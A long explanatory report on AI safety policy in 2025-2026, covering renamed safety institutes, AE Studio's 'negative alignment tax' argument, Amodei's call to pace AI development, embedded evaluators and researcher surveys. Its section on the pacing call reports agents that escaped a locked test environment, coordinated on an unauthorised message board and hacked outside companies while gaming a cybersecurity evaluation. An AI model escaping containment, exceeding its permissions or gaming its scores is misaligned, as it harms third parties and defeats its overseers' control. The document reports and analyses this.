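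The French hosts of the February 2025 summit in Paris called it the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. AE Studio noted that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, praised the speech as a "bracing" break from earlier summits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. The British government complained that it lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*.

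Vance used the brake framing mainly against regulation. He did not obviously object to technical work on making models do what people want. But people usually called both regulation and this technical work "safety", so anyone asking Washington to fund alignment now had reason to use a different word.

### What changed at the renamed institutes

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". However, it gained a team on criminal misuse, including using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said had never been central to its work.

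The institute did serious alignment research after losing "safety" from its name, although Computing had expected it to drop the risks of AI and turn to cybersecurity and crime. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that some dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. In May 2025 its researchers published a sketch of how developers might use debate between AI systems to argue that a model is safe. The institute's chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI.

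AI Now, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the institute's partnership with military scientists because it considers frontier models too vulnerable to attack for use in national security.

The American institute changed more. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and the US delegation to Paris did not include its staff. In March, Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's outside research partners no longer mentioned "AI safety" and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

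In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators, and that AI would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory". CAISI kept the job of testing models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. It also had to assess foreign AI, look for hidden malicious behaviour in it, and oppose "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad.

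That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions as agents built on American models. Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI was ahead. The safety test did serve a competitive purpose, but using tests this way gives officials a reason to publicise the flaws of foreign models and not those of American ones.

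Neither government announced a budget change when it renamed its institute. Britain had started its institute with £100 million, more than ten times what Congress first gave the American one. The British AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and its mission includes developing and testing ways to reduce risks.

CAISI has been less stable. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. By November it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described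 it as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

The competitive framing may have contributed to the office's silence, since a government promoting American AI has little to gain from publicising the technology's faults. But the office is small and keeps losing directors, so it would probably publish less under any framing.

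### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

AE Studio's argument began with a survey. In spring 2024 it asked about 125 alignment researchers about their personalities, politics and opinions of the field. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, reported their reactions to two statements:

- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." About 70% disagreed.
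- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." About 65% disagreed.

The researchers also guessed their peers' views, and they expected much more hostility to capabilities than their peers reported. If they do misjudge one another this way, some may avoid or play down useful work for fear of disapproval that is rare.

One reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax*, the 2024 essay in which AE Studio built on these results, objected that both statements were too extreme. "Some probability" could mean one in a million, and the first statement does not specify how large the advance would be. Someone who would refuse any project with a 5% chance of noticeably speeding up AI could still disagree with the first statement. Even Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to avoid capability gains does not require being certain that none will occur. The 70% figure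 therefore shows that few respondents wanted an absolute ban, but not how much acceleration they would accept.

More than 60% of the respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, according to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer report that also covers members of the effective altruism movement. AE Studio's explanation was that capabilities were advancing so quickly that researchers thought alignment work would add little to the pace. It later pitched nearly the opposite view to governments, that alignment improves AI so much that countries should compete to develop alignment techniques. Both could be true if the useful techniques have yet to be invented, but the survey included no question about that.

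The survey is also better evidence about young forum readers than about the people who run alignment teams. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through forum posts, most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years. The company promised to donate $40 for each respondent who was currently grant-funded, and it donated $3,720, which suggests that 93 people qualified, not the "over one hundred" it later mentioned. The discrepancy makes little difference to the result.

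### The negative alignment tax

AE Studio wanted researchers to aim for a negative alignment tax instead of a tax of zero. If the properties that make a system aligned also make it more capable, even a developer who cares only about winning will want them. AE Studio assumed that the commercial incentives to build powerful AI were too strong to overcome, so it wanted the same incentives to promote safety. Its ideal technique would eliminate the risk of extinction and be so useful that nobody could compete without it.

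AE Studio's main example was RLHF, because companies with little interest in catastrophic risk had adopted it to keep up with their rivals. AE Studio also pointed out that the finished GPT-4 was more useful and better aligned than the raw model it was built on. Its other example was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which scored about four times as well as its predecessor on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, or prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. AE Studio credited this to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, though OpenAI had not said that it trained o1 that way.

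Another reader argued that RLHF improves alignment and usefulness together only because people reward both, and that refusals still make a model less useful. AE Studio replied that RLHF inherently improves both, unlike techniques that can be used for either purpose.

Anthropic had found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which counts against that reply because a company can use RLHF to make a model more helpful without training it to be harmless. The commercial success of RLHF shows that customers want helpful models, but not that they will pay for the parts of alignment that protect other people.

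### When better AI is still easier to build unsafely

The most important objection concerns what the tax measures. Alignment work could make AI more useful on average while safe AI remained harder to build than unsafe AI. Suppose a country is ten years from very powerful AI by the fastest route, which is unsafe, and fifteen years from a safe version. Alignment researchers then invent a technique that makes every AI system more useful, including those that help with AI research:

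| | Without the technique | With the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Time to unsafe powerful AI | 10 years | 8 years |
| Time to safe powerful AI | 15 years | 12 years |
| Extra time for safety | 5 years | 4 years |

This technique has a negative tax in the everyday sense, since it saves time whichever system the country builds. It also narrows the gap between the two build times. But the unsafe system is still faster to build, so anyone who wants to be first will still choose it, and will now have it two years earlier. To change that choice, a technique would have to make the safe system faster to build than the unsafe one, for example by cutting its time to seven years.

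AE Studio agreed that capability gains from alignment research do not necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It said it was hoping for techniques strong enough to move developers towards safe systems, not celebrating every such gain.

This reply preserves the idea but makes the pitch less persuasive. An official who hears that alignment improves AI will think of RLHF, an existing method that AE Studio wrote "probably won't scale" to much more powerful systems. By late 2026, AE Studio's website described RLHF as a method that shapes behaviour without aligning the underlying model. Researchers have yet to discover the kind of alignment that AE Studio's argument needs.

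### From RLHF to national advantage

AE Studio took the argument to Republican lawmakers in the months before Trump's election in November 2024. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which the company published ten days after the vote, put the main inference simply: if alignment research makes AI more useful, investing in alignment is investing in American leadership. Together with its essays of 2025, the full argument runs roughly as follows:

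1. RLHF began as alignment research and made chatbots much more useful.
2. AI companies therefore use it whether or not they care about safety.
3. Other alignment techniques, many still undiscovered, could have the same effect.
4. The country that develops them will have better AI for its companies and its armed forces.
5. Most funding goes to a few popular approaches, so the government should pay for neglected ones.

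The history of RLHF mostly supports the first two claims. AE Studio listed ten recent papers to support the claim that other techniques would follow, but several concern alignment only in the broadest sense. One trains models to criticise wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which makes them better at mathematics. Another improves planning by having a model generate many answers and combine the best. A third recommends merging models to limit the performance lost to RLHF, which reduces the alignment tax but does not make it negative.

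The claim that alignment gives a country an advantage over its rivals is weaker still. OpenAI and Anthropic published their RLHF methods, and Chinese companies adopted them. AE Studio wanted government programmes to share partial results openly. Sharing would give rivals the same improvements, while secrecy would leave other countries' AI less safe. Americans who worry about extinction should want China to have good alignment techniques, unlike those who mainly want to beat China.

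The pitch also raises the question of why taxpayers should fund research that helps companies compete. AE Studio answered that companies and donors neglect unconventional ideas, most of which will fail, and pointed to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, as a model. This is a good argument for funding any kind of basic research, and it would be just as good if alignment had a small positive tax.

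### Solar panels and fighter jets

In February 2025 AE Studio compared alignment to clean energy, which people had dismissed as an expensive luxury until solar and wind became cheaper than fossil fuels in many places. The price of solar panels fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, but governments subsidised solar power for decades while it was far more expensive than coal. The comparison therefore supports accepting an alignment tax until research reduces it, and gives little reason to expect the tax to be negative from the start. AE Studio also cited Georgetown, a conservative Texan city that switched to renewable power to get low and stable prices, but the city lost about $7 million on its energy contracts in 2018 because market prices fell below what it had agreed to pay.

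A version of the same essay for conservatives used the F-16 as its example instead of solar panels. According to AE Studio, military leaders at first dismissed the light fighter's designers as naive, but its agility made it a success around the world. The example suits a military audience, but pilots wanted agility because it helps win fights, not because it was a safety feature. The alignment properties that matter most in a catastrophe may never provide a competitive advantage.

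Both versions of the essay made the same three proposals:

- **Rewards for adopting alignment methods.** Governments could offer grants, computing credits or preference in contracts to companies that use the best methods, without penalising the others.
- **Automated research.** AI agents could do alignment research on a large scale, which AE Studio thought worthwhile even if only about 1% of their output was useful.
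- **Computing power.** Data centres on federal land, or built with federal money, could have to reserve a share of their computing power for "capability-friendly" alignment research.

These proposals depend on officials being able to distinguish alignment research from capabilities research. A company could label almost any reliability improvement as alignment research and collect the grant, and AE Studio's list of ten papers shows how easily a company could do so in good faith.

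In *How Trump can make AI safe*, a Las Vegas Review-Journal article, AE Studio chief executive Judd Rosenblatt called for a "Manhattan Project" to fund unconventional alignment research. A congressional commission had already proposed such a programme to build superhuman AI, and Rosenblatt wanted it to cover both capabilities and alignment. He argued that an unaligned AI would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AI would. AE Studio's website also lists a Wall Street Journal article called "How to Beat China and Make AI Safe".

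Others had also used the Manhattan Project comparison. A proposal published by the Foundation for American Innovation called for the government to build models far more powerful than companies could afford, including potentially dangerous ones, to study them early. But Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his co-authors, who included Dan Hendrycks, warned in March 2025 that an American push for a superweapon would provoke "hostile countermeasures". Alignment research on its own would threaten China much less. The pitch is more dangerous when it includes a promise that alignment will bring America "lasting technological dominance", as Rosenblatt's did.

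Advocates could also have told politicians that safety requirements would barely affect America's lead in AI. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes this argument. It estimates that the usual safety demands would change America's position in the race by perhaps 1–2%, while America has a tenfold lead over China in computing power. This pitch is less exciting than a promise of better AI, but it doesn't depend on an undiscovered technique.

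AE Studio's account of its meetings suggests that the negative tax was only part of what persuaded Republicans. Lawmakers became alarmed when they learned how little anyone understands about the inner workings of AI models. Weak security at AI companies and Chinese theft of their technology made the problem seem urgent. AE Studio thought a large research project appealed to conservatives especially when paired with the promise of economic competitiveness. The company had an interest in this conclusion because it works on neglected approaches, and it admitted it had hesitated to lobby for them for that reason.

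### Where the public money went

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Fortune (2025) wrote that people who had worked on AI ethics and safety under President Biden were now largely out of step with an agenda of speed and deregulation. Yet the plan included a section on research into interpretability, control and robustness. It directed DARPA to start a programme on these subjects with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, and called for a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. It gave no funding figures for this work.

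According to the plan, this research was needed because developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This resembles AE Studio's case for AI that armed forces can trust. It is closer to the prerequisite framing than to a negative tax, because the claim is that the military cannot use AI it does not understand, not that understanding makes AI smarter. There is no good way to tell whether AE Studio influenced the plan, since the White House received more than 10,000 public comments while preparing it and many researchers wanted money for interpretability.

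Some conservatives outside government made a similar argument about public trust. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wrote that American leadership depends on AI spreading widely, and that this cannot happen until AI deserves people's trust.

Britain spent money on alignment more directly. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency had already committed £59 million in 2024 to Safeguarded AI, a programme seeking mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. A week after the American plan came out, the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that offered outside researchers grants of up to £1 million. Its partners included the Canadian government, Anthropic, the foundation Schmidt Sciences and Amazon's cloud business, which provided computing power. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27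 million, and 60 projects in eight countries had won grants.

British ministers mostly cited security and trust as their reasons for supporting alignment research. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that Britain could not seize the opportunity of AI "unless we mitigate its potential risks", and the government later promoted the Alignment Project partly to overcome the public distrust that slows adoption. These are economic arguments, but they concern how willing people are to use AI, and a method could make a model more trustworthy without making it more capable. They also do not depend on Britain outcompeting other countries, which suits a fund that pays researchers abroad.

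These sums are small compared with what Rosenblatt asked for. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, about a thousand times the Alignment Project's £27 million. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research, although federal research funding as a whole was due to fall the next year, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. That money is for making discoveries with AI, not for aligning it, so promising faster science was evidently a more effective way to win federal funding than promising aligned AI.

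AE Studio now presents alignment to the government as a "national asset". Three defence and intelligence marketplaces have rated its work "awardable", which means agencies may buy it without a further competition, though the rating doesn't show that any has. One listed product is a method for confining a model's dangerous knowledge to modules that its owner can switch off. A military buyer might well want this for security rather than capability, because switching off a module reduces what the model knows.

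## The 2026 call by AI companies to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the AI industry to slow down so that alignment research could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, but two days later President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. By December, outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic and had agreements with OpenAI, but a common limit on the speed of progress was still only a proposal.

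### From the June essay to a resignation

Three months earlier, in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had asked for less. He explained that Anthropic had so far campaigned mainly for transparency laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed them. The hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that governments should now regulate powerful models like aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, but the rules would set no general limit on how quickly companies could develop new ones.

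On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to do better on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Mowshowitz pointed out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models with access to such a board for months and noticed only after the attack.

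The attack did little damage, and Amodei and his colleagues had described the underlying fault, AI systems gaming their own scores, ten years earlier in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But the cleaning robot in their example only switched off its own camera, whereas OpenAI's agents cooperated and attacked other companies.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI in case the world needed them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, showing that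 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

Mowshowitz credits the letter's support partly to its wording. Its drafters wrote "pace" instead of "pause", asked only for preparation, and did not spell out the danger of extinction. Nate Soares of MIRI thought this far too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge was somewhat or extremely likely to collapse, officials would close it immediately, and its engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising the bridge's potential.

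People also used the word "pace" to ask for different things. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. That would prevent an explosion in AI progress without requiring companies to slow down from their current speed. In his September essay, Amodei did ask them to slow down, so someone could support one kind of pacing and oppose the other.

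On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

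Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation. The publicity may have affected the essay's timing, but probably not its main argument. Amodei had already signed the July letter, and Altman had been talking publicly about pacing since then.

### What Amodei proposed

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued for slowing down because of AI's growing role in building its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. He argued that the attack had done little harm only because the agents were not more capable. He feared that in 6–12 months an equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to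 it, since similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outsiders ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who jointly restrict development may break competition law, so Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government, as Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported.
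3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Evaluators could let rival companies check one another's promises to slow down, although having evaluators does not in itself slow a company down. The 2023 pause letter provided no way to check such promises.

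Amodei distinguished pacing AI development from halting it. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He wanted to slow down mainly to give alignment research more time, and believed that an extra year or two of it before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

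That would require a large slowdown, even though Amodei promised that progress would "still seem fast". If critical capabilities are a year away, gaining one extra year means moving at half the current speed, and gaining two means moving at a third. If they are only six months away, gaining even one year means moving at a third. (Amodei did not give a date for critical capabilities in general, so these are only illustrations.)

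Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, listed some uses for the time a slowdown would provide. He wanted much better interpretability, automated alignment research, stronger ways to control models, and detailed investigations of individual incidents. He also wanted better preparation for biological attacks and plenty of practice for independent auditors in overseeing AI companies.

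### Whether a pause made sense in 2023

Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He wrote that slowing down to study their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

He is partly right. A six-month pause in 2023 would have given researchers longer with GPT-4, but it would mostly have delayed today's agents without giving researchers more time to study them. A slowdown now gives researchers more time with models that misbehave in the ways that worry them and that also speed up the research. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much agents helped the best alignment researchers.

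Useful alignment research on the weak models of 2023 included Anthropic's sparse autoencoders and OpenAI's experiments with weak supervisors. With more time, researchers could have done more of this work before the models became dangerous.

Amodei's claim is weakest when applied to the rest of his own plan. Companies could have invited evaluators in, and governments could have started negotiating, before models could hack. Both mostly take time. In June Amodei had complained that Congress can take several years to act and worried that early measures were at least a year behind the technology. The 2023 letter had called for outside audits and government oversight, so its supporters had proposed a use for the time. Amodei's argument that early rules might miss the real risks is a good reason to delay detailed rules, but auditors could have practised on harmless models.

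His argument also cannot by itself settle when to slow down. Researchers will probably learn even more from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026, so the argument could always justify waiting. On his account, September 2026 was the right time because the models were becoming informative and dangerous at the same time.

### Agreement from rivals and opposition from Trump

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, in a post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). He also used the tax framing, saying that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated that he considered human-level AI more dangerous than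 nuclear weapons, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026).

Trump treated the proposal as a brake that would help China. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, and a "sick conspiracy". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Three days later, Grech noted that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended pacing since.

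On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta emphasised the need for the public to trust that AI works as intended, and that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force.

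Trump accepted safety as a way to earn trust two weeks after rejecting it as a reason to slow down. The framing may have helped, but it also helped that companies could sign the Accord without slowing down.

In early November Trump went further and said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Trump had accepted some precautions, but not Amodei's case for slowing down or for binding rules.

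### Whether companies should pace themselves

Many critics who wanted stricter control of AI did not want AI companies to provide it. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* reported that Barack Obama wanted the public to help decide AI's future and that Kamala Harris called for federal oversight and international agreements. Karpf granted that Amodei's fears were genuine but thought the proposals all benefited Anthropic. For instance, the government would require rivals to do testing and auditing that Anthropic already did.

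A slowdown that binds every company equally can also lengthen the leader's advantage. If Anthropic is three months ahead and every company moves at half speed, its rivals will take six months to reach its present position. Amodei acknowledged the commercial appeal, writing that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Altman and Musk also supported the idea, even though Karpf thought Anthropic was beating their companies. Their support is only weak evidence against the view that pacing helps only the leader, because agreeing with an essay commits them to little when its most demanding steps depend on governments.

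Karpf was also doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank examiners have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at an AI company would either be paid well by people invested in the industry, or earn far less than the staff beside them and eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before Enron collapsed.

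The companies' own promises to stop partly support this scepticism. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted several of them in a letter demanding a pause. They included Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause when its safety procedures could not keep up, which the company had weakened earlier in 2026, and OpenAI's 2025 promise to halt further development at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards. OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August for this reason, but released it in September.

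Others thought Amodei was asking for too little. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills (2026) in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that he did not believe AI could be safely scaled. He wanted the top companies to stop using their vast computing power to improve models. If he is right, a year or two of alignment research will not make it safe to continue. Amodei's plan depends on the opposite belief, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence is compatible with either view.

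Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at both OpenAI and DeepMind, went further than Kokotajlo. He argued that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a leading lab, even if others continued. The July signatories had described companies as trapped, because any that slowed alone would fall behind. Irving replied that when one company or person stops, it becomes easier for others to stop. His argument holds in Katja Grace's simple model of the arms race if the danger is great enough that each player does best by copying the other, because the first to stop then brings the other along. But that works only if rivals can see that the company has stopped and share its estimate of the danger, since a company that thinks the risk is 1% will probably take the lead instead.

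### Evaluators, a leaked bill and a second essay

By December the first of Amodei's three steps was under way. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

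These terms partly address Karpf's criticism, because a company that cannot veto a report will find it harder to hide bad findings. But the terms do not give evaluators the legal authority of a bank examiner. Six evaluators are also very few for a company with more than 5,500 staff on LinkedIn, about one for every 900 employees.

Amodei had wanted governments to require such checks, but Anthropic drew criticism when Politico published a confidential draft bill on 16 October that the company was circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden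 some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The draft bill was weaker on two points than the proposals in Amodei's June essay. He suggested that the government should authorise and inspect private evaluators, and be able to block a model whose risks were "unacceptable", a much lower bar than an imminent catastrophe. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which a court hearing would partly provide. Even so, the bill would have made it hard for officials to act on a serious danger that was not yet imminent.

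In his second essay on pacing, published in November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last two would limit how fast companies could improve their models, in addition to checking them. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working towards following all five voluntarily. He also welcomed a new hotline between the White House and China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small start on his third step.

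Amodei still considered stopping AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He believed AI could be built safely, and wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Outsiders cannot test that promise the way they can test a safety framework, because it depends on what the company believes.

### Quitting, staying and paying for a slowdown

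Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but one left the industry and the other stayed. In "Against SURA", the blogger Scott Alexander defended staying. SURA, or "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is the view that people who think their company is building something that could end the world should quit and tell the media and governments why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, explains that Alexander still supported campaigning for a global pause, which Alexander called Plan A, but objected to people who advocated only or mainly for SURA.

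Alexander wanted to keep open another option, called Plan C. The more careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as possible, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful competitors were about to overtake them. Mowshowitz replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

Vitalik Buterin, who had proposed defensive acceleration in 2023, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounted to the same thing as a much cruder plan for American dominance, because in both, people decide they are the good guys and should therefore build dangerous technology before the bad guys do. Buterin linked this to a shift among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area, from ideas that a large coalition could support to ideas that serve a small one.

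Plan C also has a practical weakness, because a company's lead over its rivals limits how long it can spend on safety. Amodei has described Anthropic's lead in early 2026 as several months, and he hopes to gain a year or two for alignment. Unless the lead grows, Plan C provides much less time than he thinks would be useful, and racing to extend the lead could make rivals speed up too.

The events of 2026 give some support to both quitting and staying. Coxon's resignation drew an enormous audience and led Anthropic's head of alignment science to confirm the main fear in public. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, says AI company employees have since invited him to speak about safety. But the July letter attracted attention because its signatories still worked at the companies. Evaluators also can do little without employees who are willing to explain what the evaluators are looking at.

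Donors face a similar choice between funding alignment research and funding efforts to slow AI down. The amount of research is roughly the number of researchers multiplied by the time they have. If 100 researchers have two years, hiring ten more adds 20 researcher-years, and so does delaying dangerous AI by about ten weeks. On this simple model, donors should pay for whichever is cheaper, and a delay becomes more valuable as more people do alignment research. But a campaign for a slowdown may fail completely, whereas alignment researchers will usually learn something.

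Regulators could also combine the two by requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on alignment and safety, one of several options set out by the AI Futures Project. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing a month, and needs to spend 1,200 on capabilities to reach a dangerous level:

| Share spent on alignment | Time to the dangerous level | Total spent on alignment by then |
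|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6 months | 63 units |
| 25% | 16 months | 400 units |

Making the share five times as large gives alignment more than six times as much computing power, because it also delays the dangerous model by over three months. The advantage shrinks if the alignment work speeds up capabilities. Mowshowitz liked the option but warned that it would be hard to define what counts toward the share, as OpenAI's promise to Superalignment had already shown.

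## Surveys, funding totals and headcounts across the period

Donors and campaigners have had to choose between framings with little evidence about which ones persuade people. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned readers to see the same alignment research described as either a brake or an enabler, then compared their willingness to fund it or work on it. The closest studies compare different arguments about AI risk, or measure opinions without varying the description. Yearly totals show that AI safety grew greatly after 2014, but framing is rarely the best explanation for that growth.

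### What machine-learning researchers liked to read

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns, who both supported AI safety work, asked about 28 machine-learning researchers to read or watch eight introductions to the subject. They had picked the participants at random from authors at three leading conferences. Each participant gave scores from 1 to 7 for how much they liked an introduction, agreed with it and learned from it, which produced roughly these rankings:

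| Author and subject | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, how AI changes as it grows | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Vael Gates, what AI researchers think about AI | 2nd | 2nd (tie) | 2nd |
| Sam Bowman, why language researchers should care about safety | 3rd (tie) | 2nd (tie) | 3rd |
| John Schulman, common arguments about alignment | 3rd (tie) | 2nd (tie) | 4th (tie) |
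| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3rd (tie) | 2nd (tie) | 4th (tie) |
| Paul Christiano, current alignment work | 6th (tie) | – | 4th (tie) |
| Ajeya Cotra, why alignment could be hard | 6th (tie) | 6th (tie) | 4th (tie) |
| Joe Carlsmith, existential risk from power-seeking AI | 8th | 6th (tie) | 8th |

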